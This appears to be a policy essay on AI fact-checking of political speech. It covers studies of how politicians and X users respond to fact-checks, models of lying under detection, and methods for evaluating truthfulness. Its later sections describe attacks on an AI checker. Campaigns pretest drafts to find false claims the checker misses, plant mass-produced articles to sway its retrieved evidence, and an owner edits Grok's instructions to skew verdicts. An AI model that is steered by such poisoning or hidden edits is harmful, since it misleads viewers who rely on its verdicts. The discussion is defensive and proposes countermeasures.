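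Politicians might have feared another check because they thought Pagella Politica was now watching them closely. Mattozzi and colleagues found this implausible because repeat checks were rare. Before the study, 31 of the 55 politicians had received at least one bad verdict, but only 11 had received more than one, and the typical gap between bad verdicts was 98 days. But politicians may not have known these figures, and one who had just seen their name in a fact-checker's tweet may well have overestimated the risk, as people often do after a burglary or a car accident. The researchers did not directly measure what the politicians expected.

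The researchers favor the explanation that each bad verdict hurts a politician more than the one before. Voters or party leaders might forgive one false claim but not three, or politicians might start to see themselves as dishonest. Suppose a false claim gains a politician 2 points, and there is a 50% chance that the relevant people see and accept a check of it. If a first bad verdict would lose the politician 3 points, the expected loss is 1.5 points, and the claim is worth making. If a second would lose them 6 points, the expected loss is 3, and the politician should be more careful after the first.

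Politicians who have been checked may make fewer false claims because they fear another check, or because each further false verdict would hurt them more. The evidence doesn't clearly favour the second explanation over the first. Fear would last only if more checks followed, which an automated system could ensure. People would have to remember earlier verdicts for the harm to grow, so an operator would need to publish each politician's record as well as the captions.

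Some politicians may also respond to fact-checks because accuracy is useful to them. The American Press Institute reported that people working on campaigns and in government said fact-checks had changed what some politicians said. It also described politicians who invited scrutiny. In a 2015 speech listing his achievements, Barack Obama told his audience, "I want everybody to do a fact check." These are anecdotes, but they suggest that politicians care about having their claims confirmed as well as about bad verdicts.

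### Claims that presidential candidates stopped repeating

Lim's *Can Fact-checking Prevent Politicians from Lying?* estimates that a "false" verdict made presidential candidates 9.5 percentage points less likely to repeat a claim. According to Poynter, the analysis covered the 2012 and 2016 elections, and the estimates for 2016 were 14.5 points for Hillary Clinton and 9.2 for Donald Trump. Legislators and middle-ranking MPs get little attention, so one check could matter more to them than to a presidential candidate.

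Candidates drop many lines as the news moves on, so Lim needed to know how often they would have repeated the claims without a check. Lim compared claims rated false with claims rated true and with checkable claims that nobody had checked. Lim also accounted for topic, since a candidate might drop a whole subject rather than just one false statement about it. In a placebo test, Lim replaced the real dates of the checks with invented ones to see whether candidates' behaviour also appeared to change at other times.

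A 9.5-point reduction means that for every ten or eleven claims fact-checkers rated false, candidates dropped about one that they would otherwise have repeated. That would be a modest improvement if they normally repeated half of their false claims, and a large one if they normally repeated a fifth.

The estimate suggests that even presidential candidates respond a little to being checked. But the fact-checkers chose which claims to check, so Lim's comparisons are less reliable than they would be if the claims had been chosen at random. Candidates may also have replaced a discredited claim with a new false one, which an operator that measured only repetition would count as a success.

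### Corrected users on X and Twitter

Evidence from social media points the other way. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* covers 19,854 accounts on X between October 2022 and June 2024. The researchers compared accounts that had a Community Note displayed on a post with accounts whose proposed notes X never displayed. They collected almost 12 million posts from the four weeks before and the four weeks after each note.

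After their first displayed note, the accounts posted about as much as the comparison accounts. The number of posts that an AI model classified as misleading also did not fall. The estimate was a 3.8% increase, with a plausible range from a 0.7% decrease to an 8.4% increase, but it covered only the four days after the note.

The AI model's mistakes might hide some improvement. If it made mistakes as often on X as it did on PolitiFact's claims, and a fifth of an account's posts were misleading, a 10% drop in misleading posts would look like a drop of about 4%. But even a 4% drop is outside the plausible range, so the notes probably didn't reduce misleading posts by as much as 10%.

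The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading content beforehand published 10.2% more posts in the four weeks after a note than the comparison would predict. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The share of their posts that were misleading didn't clearly change, so they seem to have posted more in general.

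The increase was clearest for misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic. The researchers suggest that some users may have moved to subjects that attract fewer notes, but these users may already have been posting more about such subjects. For misleading posts that were political or highly toxic, the estimated increase was 4.3% and could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that fact-checks provoke politicians into making more false claims about politics.

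An earlier experiment found that a correction could make people share slightly worse content. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a correction makes people pay more attention to accuracy or makes them defensive or distracted. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, they found 2,000 Twitter users who had posted one of 11 false political stories. Bots that looked human then replied politely that the story might not be true and linked to a Snopes fact-check.

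Over the next 24 hours, the news sources that the users retweeted were about 1% lower in quality, and their retweets were slightly more partisan and about 3% more toxic. The tweets that users wrote themselves did not get worse. Mosleh and colleagues think that the public correction made people think about embarrassment or other social concerns instead of accuracy. This would mainly affect retweets, because people spend little time deciding what to retweet.

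The changes were small, and the researchers measured them over a single day. People's own tweets did not change, which agrees with the later findings on X. This result is more relevant to political speech because a debate answer or prepared speech has more in common with an original tweet than with a retweet, though a politician's retweets could still get worse.

How a correction is delivered may also matter. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Bobek and Pröllochs, found that corrections by individual users can push people back towards others who share their views, while Community Notes seem to reduce this effect.

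### Why politicians and ordinary users may react differently

The table shows the main estimates as percentages of the starting level. The plausible ranges are 95% intervals, published by the researchers or calculated from their standard errors.

| Speakers and outcome | Estimated change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| US state legislators after warnings: share who drew criticism for inaccuracy | −55% | About 0 to −100% |
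| Italian MPs after a published check: incorrect statements a week, compared with others in the draw | −40% | −6% to −74% |
| X accounts after a displayed note: misleading posts | +4% | −1% to +8% |

The ranges for politicians are wide enough to include small effects, and the range for Italian MPs is probably too narrow, because the usual formulas tend to overstate precision when so few people receive a treatment. Some of the apparent difference between the results for politicians and X users could therefore be due to chance. If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that politicians have more to lose.

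An MP who wants a ministerial post needs party leaders to see them as competent, while many people on X have no public career to protect. A misleading post can also bring an ordinary user attention, and a note appears only after the post has received most of it. The X data don't directly test whether politicians respond differently, because the researchers did not analyse elected officials separately. They found that verified accounts and accounts with more followers responded no differently from others. But a large following is a poor substitute for holding office, since an influencer doesn't have to win an election or a promotion.

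The type of check may also matter. Pagella Politica published a full article under its own name and tagged the politician. A Community Note is a few lines by anonymous volunteers, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the people who received one had noticed it. People responded no differently to notes that Community Notes raters judged more helpful. This suggests better wording alone would not have changed the result, but X had displayed all of these notes, so they probably varied little in quality.

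How often people were checked is a less convincing explanation. Italian MPs were rarely checked, while 76% of the displayed notes in the X data went to accounts with more than one, so those users may have stopped caring. But the main results on X concern each account's first displayed note, which didn't reduce misleading posts either. Later notes had no clear effect on how much people posted, whether it was their second or sixth. This is also evidence against the idea that each correction hurts more than the last, at least for ordinary users.

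No study has varied the speaker, the checker and the frequency separately, so the reason remains uncertain. An automated system for debates would check politicians, as the Italian trial did, but how often it checked them, and perhaps how seriously they took it, would be closer to Community Notes. An operator can make it more like the Italian trial by publishing the evidence under a newsroom's name and sending every verdict to the politician. This would cost little, and politicians would be less likely to miss a bad rating that was on screen for only a few seconds. It is unclear whether the effect would survive if politicians received dozens of verdicts a night.

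### Prominent politicians who repeat debunked claims

Some politicians keep making a claim long after fact-checkers have shown it to be false. During the 2020 campaign, Trump's attacks on the integrity of US elections grew louder and more frequent, according to Bailard and colleagues, and Republican candidates allied with him made similar false claims before the 2022 midterms. Lim's estimate suggests that Trump dropped some claims in 2016 after a "false" verdict. The two findings are compatible if politicians drop claims they can easily replace and keep those that matter most to them.

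Under the earlier rule, politicians keep making the false claims with a large *g*. A candidate who exaggerates a jobs figure can usually switch to the correct one, but a candidate who says that opponents rigged an election has no accurate claim that would serve the same purpose. Someone like Trump also risks little by repeating a false claim, since his supporters barely reacted to corrections in the experiments described earlier.

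Fact-checking may deter politicians even less once they have a long record of falsehoods. A second bad verdict may hurt a politician more than the first, but a thousandth probably doesn't hurt more than the 999th, because everyone who would change their mind about the politician has already done so. The harm from each new verdict could therefore rise over the first few and then level off. The Italian trial covered politicians early in that sequence, while PolitiFact's checks of Trump cover one near the end.

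Less famous politicians have more to fear from fact-checks, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Voters know less about them and are less likely to have firm opinions of them, and these politicians often can't afford to answer a bad verdict with advertising. But they may still copy a famous ally's claim if they don't expect anyone to check them. The Italian trial found no sign that checking one politician made party colleagues more careful. Correcting a party leader may therefore not restrain the candidates who repeat the leader's claims, so an operator would do better to check those candidates too.

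Politicians at any level can also benefit from the delay before a check is published. *Fact-checking, reputation and political falsehoods in Italy and the US* argues that politicians make more false statements as an election approaches, both because votes are at stake and because the check may not appear until after election day. If a newsroom needs two days to check a claim made the night before the vote, its check will come too late. An automated system could respond within a minute, so its advantage over human checkers should be greatest in the last days of a campaign.

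## What politicians would do if every claim were checked

In all the field studies, politicians were rarely checked. PolitiFact rated about one in 45 of the legislators in the letter experiment, and Pagella Politica checked one politician a week in the Italian trial. Nobody seems to have studied politicians who expect a verdict on every factual claim, so predictions about them are inferred from these studies, laboratory experiments and formal models.

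### When constant checks would stop deterring

Under the earlier rule, a false claim benefits the speaker overall when the gain, *g*, is greater than *p × v × c*. Suppose a false claim gains a politician 1 point but would lose them 20 if the whole relevant audience saw and accepted a check of it. The other numbers in the table are also illustrative.

| Situation | *p* | *v* | *c* | Expected cost | Does the claim pay? |
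|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare checks | 0.02 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Every claim checked, same attention | 1 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | No |
| Every claim checked, most people stop attending | 1 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Every claim checked, half the attention and a quarter of the harm | 1 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 | Yes |

Constant checking makes the claim a net loss for the speaker only if people keep reading the verdicts and caring about them. Even in the last two rows, the speaker has more reason to be accurate than under rare checks, because false claims worth between 0.12 and about 0.75 points no longer bring a net gain, though a claim worth a full point still does.

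If inattention were the only change, *v* would have to fall from 0.3 to below 0.05 before the claim benefited the speaker again. That seems unlikely in a single debate, where 48 claims, a fifth of them false, would produce about ten correct flags. It seems more plausible over a campaign with hundreds of speeches and thousands of flags.

On these numbers, an operator could deter this politician by checking slightly more than one in six claims, if politicians couldn't predict which ones it would pick. The software could also check every claim, display only the most serious falsehoods and put the rest in a public record. A politician planning a serious falsehood would then expect it to be checked, and viewers would have only a few captions to read.

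*Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022) analyses a model in which a fact-checker does best by checking everything if each check costs less than a certain amount, and checking nothing otherwise. AI has made checks much cheaper, but a fact-checker must also weigh the attention each check takes from viewers, which AI does not reduce.

### Whether a flag would still hurt

Mattozzi and colleagues suggested that each bad verdict hurts a politician more than the last. If so, constant checking would have a larger effect than the table implies. A careless politician would receive the less harmful early verdicts in one debate, and every false claim after that would do serious damage.

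The opposing argument is that a flag hurts a candidate because flags are unusual. If nearly every candidate got at least one, voters would learn very little from a single flag, as in the earlier example of careful and careless candidates.

They could still learn from the totals, which would average about one flag for the careful candidate and five for the careless one. The stigma would probably attach to the number of flags instead of to any single flag, so the penalty for each claim would be smaller. If a candidate lost 20 points by looking careless instead of careful, the loss would average about 5.6 points for each of the 3.6 extra flags. With *v* at 0.3, the expected loss would be 1.7 points, still enough to deter a claim worth 1.

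The size of the penalty would also depend on how often other politicians are flagged. A member with many flags would stand out in a legislature where most members get few, but not in one where everyone gets many. The same software could therefore stop careful politicians from becoming careless in one legislature but change very little in another.

Some voters may not care about the count. *When liars are considered honest* (Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty based on accuracy from honesty based on sincerity. A fact-checker can measure only accuracy, so a voter who values sincerity may still consider a politician honest for saying what they really believe, however many of their claims are flagged. Voters do reward honesty; according to the same article, the perceived integrity of US presidents has been an important driver of their approval.

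### How better detection could produce more lies

Some economists' models predict that politicians would lie more if checkers caught more lies. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) uses the example of politicians who always want a war and voters who want one only when it would be good for them. The numbers below are invented to fit that model.

Suppose a war would be good for voters in 30 of 100 cases, and voters support it if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without checks, politicians say "war is good" in all 30 good cases and in 30 of the 70 bad ones. Voters who hear the claim know it is true half the time, which is just enough for them to support the war.

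Suppose a checker catches half of all lies. If politicians lied as often as before, the checker would catch 15 of their 30 lies, and two-thirds of the unflagged claims would be true. Voters would have more reason to believe an unflagged claim than they needed, so politicians could lie more and still be believed. They would then lie in 60 of the 70 bad cases. The checker would catch 30 of these lies and miss 30, so voters would support as many bad wars as before. Weak checking can therefore double the number of lies and leave voters no better off.

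With these numbers, voters start to gain once the checker catches more than 57% of lies, because politicians run out of bad cases to lie about. The checkers in the earlier examples caught lies at a much higher rate. But a lie counts as caught here only if voters learn of it, which also depends on whether they see and believe the verdict.

The result assumes, as Min and Ederer state openly, that politicians lose nothing by being caught except support in that one case. They acknowledge that a dislike of being caught would work largely in the opposite direction. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied speakers who face a penalty for lying that grows with the size of the lie. As the penalty rises, they get closer to the truth. But however high it is, almost all of them still exaggerate, because listeners expect exaggeration and would assume that someone telling the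 plain truth was exaggerating too. If this applies to politics, heavy penalties would shrink falsehoods more reliably than they would eliminate them.

*Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* presents a model that combines the two patterns. In it, better detection increases lying when the detector catches few lies and reduces lying when the detector already catches many. This is partly because a lie that gets past a detector people trust is more persuasive.

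The prediction that fact-checking would increase lying has little support from laboratory evidence. Samad, an economist at Utah State University, had people send messages that a fact-checking device might flag as false. They lied no more often with the device than without it, which Samad attributes to a dislike of lying. Politicians may dislike lying less, but they also have careers to lose. More lying is therefore a risk mainly where viewers notice few verdicts and politicians lose little by being caught, as in the last two rows of the first table.

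### Saying less, or saying nothing checkable

Politicians can stop making false claims without making more true ones. In the Italian trial, the ten politicians made an average of 52 statements a week before the checks, and only 1.7 of those were checkable. After a check, their total fell by an estimated 6.5 statements a week, though chance can't quite be ruled out as the cause. Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that politicians replaced incorrect statements with silence or statements that nobody could verify.

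The evidence that politicians talked less is stronger than the evidence that they became vaguer. They made 6.5 fewer statements a week, and only about 0.4 of those were checkable, so the number of uncheckable statements seems to have fallen too, by about six a week. The averages imply that the uncheckable share of all statements rose only from 96.7% to 97.1%.

Politicians facing constant checks might speak more vaguely, because they can't stay silent in a debate. The challenger in the invented governor's race could say that "working families are paying the price" instead of that unemployment had doubled. Nobody could mark that false, and it might win him as many votes.

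Most political speech is already uncheckable. Across all the samples in the Italian project, only 2,257 of 62,918 statements were checkable, and 448 were incorrect, so even a perfect checker would have flagged about one statement in 140. The statements came from news agencies, which report every kind of political comment, so a debate probably contains a higher share of factual claims. The checkable statements may also matter more than the rest, since a false unemployment figure can do more harm than a vague promise.

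Listeners can learn something from a vague answer if they know how to interpret it. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022) describes a model in which speakers with the best news make precise, true claims, and those with the worst news falsely make the same claims and sometimes get caught. Speakers in the middle make a vague claim that nobody inspects. For example, a governor who had halved unemployment would give the figures, a governor who had doubled it might invent similar ones, and a governor with a mediocre record would talk about "real progress on jobs".

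If software checked every precise claim, the governor with the worst record would probably turn vague as well. Voters could then conclude only that a vague governor's record wasn't good, but that might be enough for them to learn the truth. Kartik extended his model to speakers who can be vague or silent. In one case, speakers have such strong reasons not to lie that listeners still learn the truth. Listeners assume the worst of anyone who withholds the facts, so everyone with something better to report reports it. Real voters may not be so suspicious, but a moderator can help them by asking, "What was the rate when she took office, and what is it now?"

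Making facts easier to check can also lead speakers to provide less information. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, model a speaker who must spend resources to inform an audience that can also check the facts itself. When checking gets easier, the speaker may tell the audience less, since some doubters will discover good news on their own. Under some conditions, people check more often but end up less well informed, because their checks don't make up for what the speaker no longer tells them. The model covers sellers and organisations as well as politicians, and it assumes that people do the checking themselves. Even so, the result is a good reason not to judge a fact-checking system by the number of checks it produces.

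### Misleading people with true statements

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of the words, from deception, which depends on what the audience concludes. A speaker can therefore deceive people without lying. In the invented race, the state's unemployment rate was 3.0% when the governor took office, peaked at 6.1% in 2025, and has since fallen to 4.5%. Both candidates can use these figures to mislead:

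- The challenger says, "Unemployment more than doubled on her watch." He leaves out the recovery.
- The governor says, "Unemployment has fallen by a quarter since last year." She leaves out that it is still half as high again as when she started.

Both statements are true, and a checker that judged only the literal words would approve both. Constant checking would make claims like these more attractive, because they give the speaker much of the benefit of a false claim at little risk.

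A rule against falsehoods might even help a speaker, because the audience would have more reason to believe what it hears. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies speakers who can be as vague as they like but cannot say anything false. Depending on what the speaker and the audience want, the speaker can end up better or worse off than without the rule.

AI can flag missing context in simple cases like this one. The software could retrieve the monthly figures for the governor's whole term and show the same chart after either statement. Deciding which missing facts matter is harder. Every statistic leaves something out, and a critic could demand the national rate, the number of people who had stopped looking for work, or the effect of a factory closure that began under the previous governor. Software that flagged every omission would flag almost every claim, but if it flagged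 only the important ones, its judgement of what is important could favour one side.

Current models may not be good at this. GPT-5.4 identified only 9% of the claims with conflicting evidence in the OpenFC test, although missing context is not quite the same problem. Viewers may also ignore the result, since a "half true" banner had no detectable effect in Wintersieck's experiment. A chart with no verdict is probably better. Community Notes take a similar approach, usually adding context instead of rating a post true or false (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*).

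Politicians can also benefit from misleading material that they didn't produce. In June 2026 a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated adverts mocking James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one in which a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". The scene never happened, but software that searches transcripts for factual claims would find few in a song parody. Because the nonprofit made the adverts, a debate checker would also have no statement by Talarico's opponent to flag.

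### Attacking the checker

Constant checking would give politicians more reason to attack the checker. With the numbers in the first table, a politician who persuaded everyone to ignore rare checks would gain only 0.12 points per false claim. Under constant checks with attentive viewers, the politician would have to give up the claim, so discrediting the checker would gain them a full point, about eight times as much.

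Such attacks are already common. At the GlobalFact conference in June 2026, Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, said fact-checkers had been "under attack by political players who would shirk accountability". She also said that AI-generated summaries and large platforms were eroding their income (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

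One tactic is to call fact-checking censorship. Molloy (2026), in *Ten Years After “Post-Truth,” Fact-Checking Is “Censorship”*, argues that the people whose claims were being checked had "found the word that worked". Fact-checkers in Romania, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Moldova and Hungary have faced the same accusation, and Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt* advises others to expect it and plan for online harassment. A caption doesn't remove or hide anything the politician said, so a broadcaster has a better answer to this charge than a platform that limits the spread of posts.

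Critics can also attack a fact-checker over its finances. *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026), a statement by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), describes a coordinated campaign against the network's Albanian member, Faktoje. Media outlets questioned Faktoje's funding and independence using financial statements it had published voluntarily. Faktoje linked the campaign to its work for Meta, which included checking claims about protests in Albania. These accounts come from Faktoje and its allies, but they show that openness doesn't protect a fact-checker from suspicion.

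Other politicians try to use a fact-checker's authority against their opponents. The journalist Mark Stencel found that US campaigns used fact-checks to research their opponents and sometimes twisted the findings in adverts that named the fact-checking organisation, according to *US politics adapts to media fact-checking, study finds*. Constant checking would give them far more verdicts to choose from. A candidate with 50 flagged claims could still run an advert about an opponent's three worst ones. An operator could make this harder by publishing both candidates' totals in a form that journalists can quote.

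### Controlling the checker

A platform's owner can stop showing fact-checks. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, citing bias. It argued that the programme may have suppressed acceptable political commentary, and fact-checkers disputed this. Meta had previously stopped its algorithms from promoting posts that fact-checkers rated false, but it does not do this to posts with Community Notes, according to Augenstein and colleagues. The change therefore reduced both the penalty for posts judged false and the role of professional fact-checkers.

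In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end (Bell, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, 2026). Meta's oversight board asked it to keep both (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

Meta said that more than 200 million people in the US saw a Community Note in July. But Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, pointed out that its 1.4 million contributors had produced only about 50,000 notes in a year and a half, or one for every 28 contributors. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. A politician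 whose party had lobbied for such a change would have lowered *p* for every ally at once.

The owner of an AI checker has more direct control, because one edit to its instructions can alter every verdict. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk, its owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Its developer, xAI, blamed an employee and reversed the change. Users noticed that edit because they could see Grok's instructions, but they might not notice a change made in training. A broadcaster that buys a checker could protect itself by running the same few hundred claims through it every week and investigating any verdict that changes without new evidence.

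Outsiders can influence a checker through the evidence it finds. If software follows the majority of its search results, as LiveFC does, a campaign could plant enough false articles to decide the verdict. AI makes such articles almost free to write. Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, has published millions of articles that few people read. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in 2025 that leading chatbots sometimes repeated the network's claims. Planted pages should work best on obscure local subjects, where little genuine coverage contradicts them.

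An operator can defend against this by giving official statistics and established news outlets more weight than unknown sites. But a government could then mislead the checker by changing or withholding its own statistics. The operator should therefore keep an archive of important official figures and alert editors when an agency revises or removes them.

Volunteer fact-checkers are another target. Augenstein and colleagues warn that coordinated groups could suppress valid Community Notes. The panel of party supporters described earlier would be even easier to manipulate, because a campaign could ask its 15 panellists to reject every verdict against its candidate. To prevent this, the operator would need to choose panellists at random and keep their names secret.

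### Checking a speech before giving it

Politicians can use the same software on their own drafts. At its best, this would improve accuracy without anyone being flagged. A state legislator with no research staff could catch a wrong figure in a minute, and a candidate who believed a false claim would learn it was false before repeating it to thousands of people. Deterrence can't correct honest mistakes, so catching them in drafts could be one of the largest benefits of easy checking.

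The software would be just as useful to a speechwriter who wanted to mislead. If it rejected "unemployment doubled", the writer could ask for 20 other wordings and choose the most damaging one that passed. "Unemployment more than doubled at its worst" is true and leaves much the same impression. Speeches would contain fewer false statements, but voters would learn no more from them than before.

Testing claims in advance would also show a campaign which false ones the checker misses. Suppose the checker misses 10% of false claims, and a campaign drafts 20 of them. About two would pass, and the campaign could drop the other 18. The audience would hear two false claims instead of 20, but the live checker would flag neither, so the candidate would appear to have a perfect record. If the campaign reworded the rejected claims and tested them again, more would pass.

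An operator could make this harder by changing the model regularly, or by having editors check a random sample of the claims that pass. Keeping the software private would also help, but it would deny honest politicians a useful tool, and large campaigns could build a close copy anyway. A public version that showed the relevant evidence without giving a verdict might be a good compromise. It would let politicians find the right figure while revealing less about which false claims the live system would miss.

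The operator faces a similar problem in setting the threshold for a flag. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) found, in a formal model, that detectors that raise alarms readily encourage truth-telling, while those that seldom raise them encourage falsehood. A high threshold would also leave more room for a campaign that has tested its claims in advance.

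### Where constant checking has the best chance

The case for constant checking is strongest for politicians whom nobody checks now. Fact-checkers covered 0.6% of US state legislators in 2022, far below the rate of one claim in six needed to deter the false claim in the first table. Software could exceed that rate immediately. Many of these politicians would get only a few flags a year, so each flag would still stand out.

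Some speakers may need little encouragement to tell the truth. *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) reports experiments in which people recorded true and false video messages about news events. They wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable. Most told the truth when they had to persuade an audience, even though they were paid to lie, but most lied when they didn't have to persuade anyone. If inexperienced politicians think the same way, a checker could reinforce a habit they already have. Experienced politicians may have learned that falsehoods persuade just as well.

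Constant checking would also end the argument over which claims to check. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, report that US fact-checkers scrutinise Republicans more and find a higher share of their claims false. Greene and colleagues found that PolitiFact checked Republicans and Democrats in Congress at about the same rate, so the pattern may depend on which politicians researchers count.

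Evidence of accuracy may help an automated checker persuade sceptics. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) found in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* that automated corrections worked better when they fitted what people already believed. The difference was smaller when they told people that the checker was 97% accurate. An operator could therefore raise *v* among the speaker's supporters by publishing the checker's error rates, provided they were low and independently measured.

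Speed could matter most, because it can reduce *g* as well as increase the penalty for being caught. Politicians often make false claims to get a headline or a clip that spreads overnight. If reporters have the correct figure within a minute, they can include it in their first story or leave the claim out. Fact-checkers can act even sooner when they expect a claim, and the Reuters Institute recommends publishing explanations of subjects such as postal voting before false stories about them spread.

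Suppose fast checks reduced the value of the false claim in the first table from 1 point to 0.5. The claim would then no longer be worth making, even if most viewers had stopped reading the captions, because the expected loss would still be 0.8 points. In that case, getting the verdict to the reporters covering the speech would matter more than getting it to the people watching.

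## How to test whether speech has become more truthful

No trial of AI fact-checking of politicians seems to be registered or running, so the first operators will have to test for themselves whether their systems work. They will need a measure of truthfulness that the system can't distort and a fair comparison with politicians it doesn't yet check.

### Why published ratings are the wrong measure

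The share of "false" verdicts in a fact-checker's archive would be the easiest measure, but it depends on which claims the staff choose to check. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee and colleagues found that only about 6.5% of the claims checked by Snopes and PolitiFact were checked by both, and that the two sites almost never contradicted each other on those claims. Yet 28.65% of all Snopes checks were rated "true" or "mostly true", compared with 10.95% of PolitiFact's. An evaluator who used PolitiFact's ratings for the year before a system started and Snopes's for the year after would conclude that the share of true claims had more than doubled.

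Which claims get checked can also depend on a newsroom's politics. *Both Judge and Party?* (Louis-Sidois, 2025) studied the six main general-interest French fact-checkers, all of which belong to media outlets. They were less likely to check people and groups who shared their outlet's politics, and when they did check them, they were more likely to pick statements that they rated correct. These differences grew before elections, and US fact-checkers showed similar patterns. Comparing fact-checks from a campaign with those from the quieter months before it would therefore partly measure a change in which claims fact-checkers chose.

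Even a neutral fact-checker's ratings could mislead. In Andreottola and Louis-Sidois's model, a fact-checker who only wants to catch false claims focuses on the politician more likely to make them. That politician becomes more careful, until both politicians' claims are equally likely to be false. Their ratings then show the same share of false claims, even if one of them has true facts to offer much less often. From 2009 to early 2013, PolitiFact rated 69% of about 2,200 Republican statements "half true" or worse, compared with 56% of about 1,200 Democratic ones. In the model, either a strong bias towards Democrats or a weak bias towards Republicans could produce that gap.

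An archive of fact-checks may also fail to show an improvement. A newsroom with enough staff to debunk ten false claims a week will probably debunk ten whether politicians made 200 that week or 100.

Nyhan and Reifler measured public criticism of legislators because they couldn't assess every statement by more than a thousand people. That measure would be even worse for a live system, because every caption gives journalists a new reason to question a politician. Criticism could rise even if politicians made fewer false claims.

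### Counting claims in a random sample of speech

A better method starts from everything politicians say, as Mattozzi and colleagues did with news agency reports in Italy. The evaluator should also collect speech from places where the checker doesn't run, because a candidate might move a false claim from the debate to a rally. The coding could then work like this:

1. Record speeches, debates, interviews and posts, starting at least three months before the checker does.
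2. Draw short passages at random for each speaker and month.
3. Cut out the captions and any mention of the checker, and shuffle the passages.
4. Have two people code every claim separately, using only evidence that was available on the day, and a third person settle their disagreements.

The coders need to know who is speaking and when, so they can look up the right figures, but they should not know whether the checker was running. At the end, the evaluator can ask them to guess whether it was. If they guess right much more often than they would by chance, their expectations may have influenced their coding.

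The evaluator sorts each statement into one of five groups: not checkable, correct, incorrect, correct but misleading, and impossible to settle. Correct but misleading statements are the hardest to judge. One coder could write down what an ordinary listener would conclude, and another could check that conclusion without seeing the original sentence. For example, the first coder might read "Unemployment more than doubled on her watch" and write, "Unemployment is now more than twice what it was." That conclusion is false in the invented governor's race, so the original claim counts as correct but misleading. The evaluator should also play voters some passages with no verdicts attached and ask them what the unemployment rate is now.

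Coders will disagree about whether some claims are true, so the evaluator should repeat the analysis using only claims on which they were unanimous. In an early version of Renault and colleagues' study, the professionals agreed on only 64% of posts. Nyhan and Reifler's coders had the easier task of judging whether an article questioned a legislator's claim, and they agreed 95% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.876 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

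Coders' mistakes can hide a real improvement. If coders recognise 90% of false claims but also mark 10% of true ones as false, a fall in false claims from 20% to 10% will look like a fall from 26% to 18%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random errors tend to weaken the relationships researchers observe, while systematic errors push results in one direction.

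### Why the checker must not score itself

The checker's own count of false claims is an unreliable measure of truthfulness, even though using it would save money because the checker already assesses every claim. A campaign can test its drafts on the same software and reword its false claims until they all pass. The count would then fall to zero, although the speech is as false as before.

The software's flag count can also fall when the speech hasn't changed. In the earlier example of 100 claims, a strict threshold cut the number of flags from 26 to about 16, so an operator who tightened the threshold halfway through a trial would see flags fall by about 40%. To detect this, the evaluator can run the same set of old recordings through each new version of the software.

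Judging the speech with a different AI model would be safer than using the fact-checker itself, but the two might make the same mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes how replacing correct labels with an AI's labels can change the size of an estimated effect, or even make a decrease look like an increase.

Human coders can test an AI scorer on a sample. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used two professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in 198 AI-written messages and rate their accuracy from 0 to 100, then calculated how closely the AI's scores correlated with theirs. A high correlation alone is not enough, because a model that rated every message exactly ten points too low would still correlate perfectly.

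The evaluator can also use the human-coded sample to correct the AI's total. If the AI marks 12% of claims as false where the checker is running, and human coders find that this is four points too low, the corrected figure is 16%. Places without the checker need a separate correction, because the AI's errors may change once politicians start tailoring their words to the checker.

### Switching the system on at random dates

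If an operator only compares speech before and after the launch, an election or a new party leader could explain any difference. Randomizing the start dates helps to solve this. Suppose 12 city councils agree to take part, and two randomly chosen councils start using the fact-checker each month. Until the last two start, the evaluator can compare councils that have the fact-checker with those still waiting for it. Every council eventually gets it, which should make recruitment easier.

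Councils that started fact-checking earlier shouldn't be used as the comparison for councils that start later. If their members are still becoming more careful in April, a council that starts in April will seem to improve less than it did. Mattozzi and colleagues left already-checked politicians out of their comparison group for this reason.

Operators could also draw lots for debates or individual speakers, but the answers would be different.

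| What the lots decide | What the trial can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| When each legislature or council starts | The effect of constant checking on all members, flagged or not | How much of the effect comes from the members' own verdicts |
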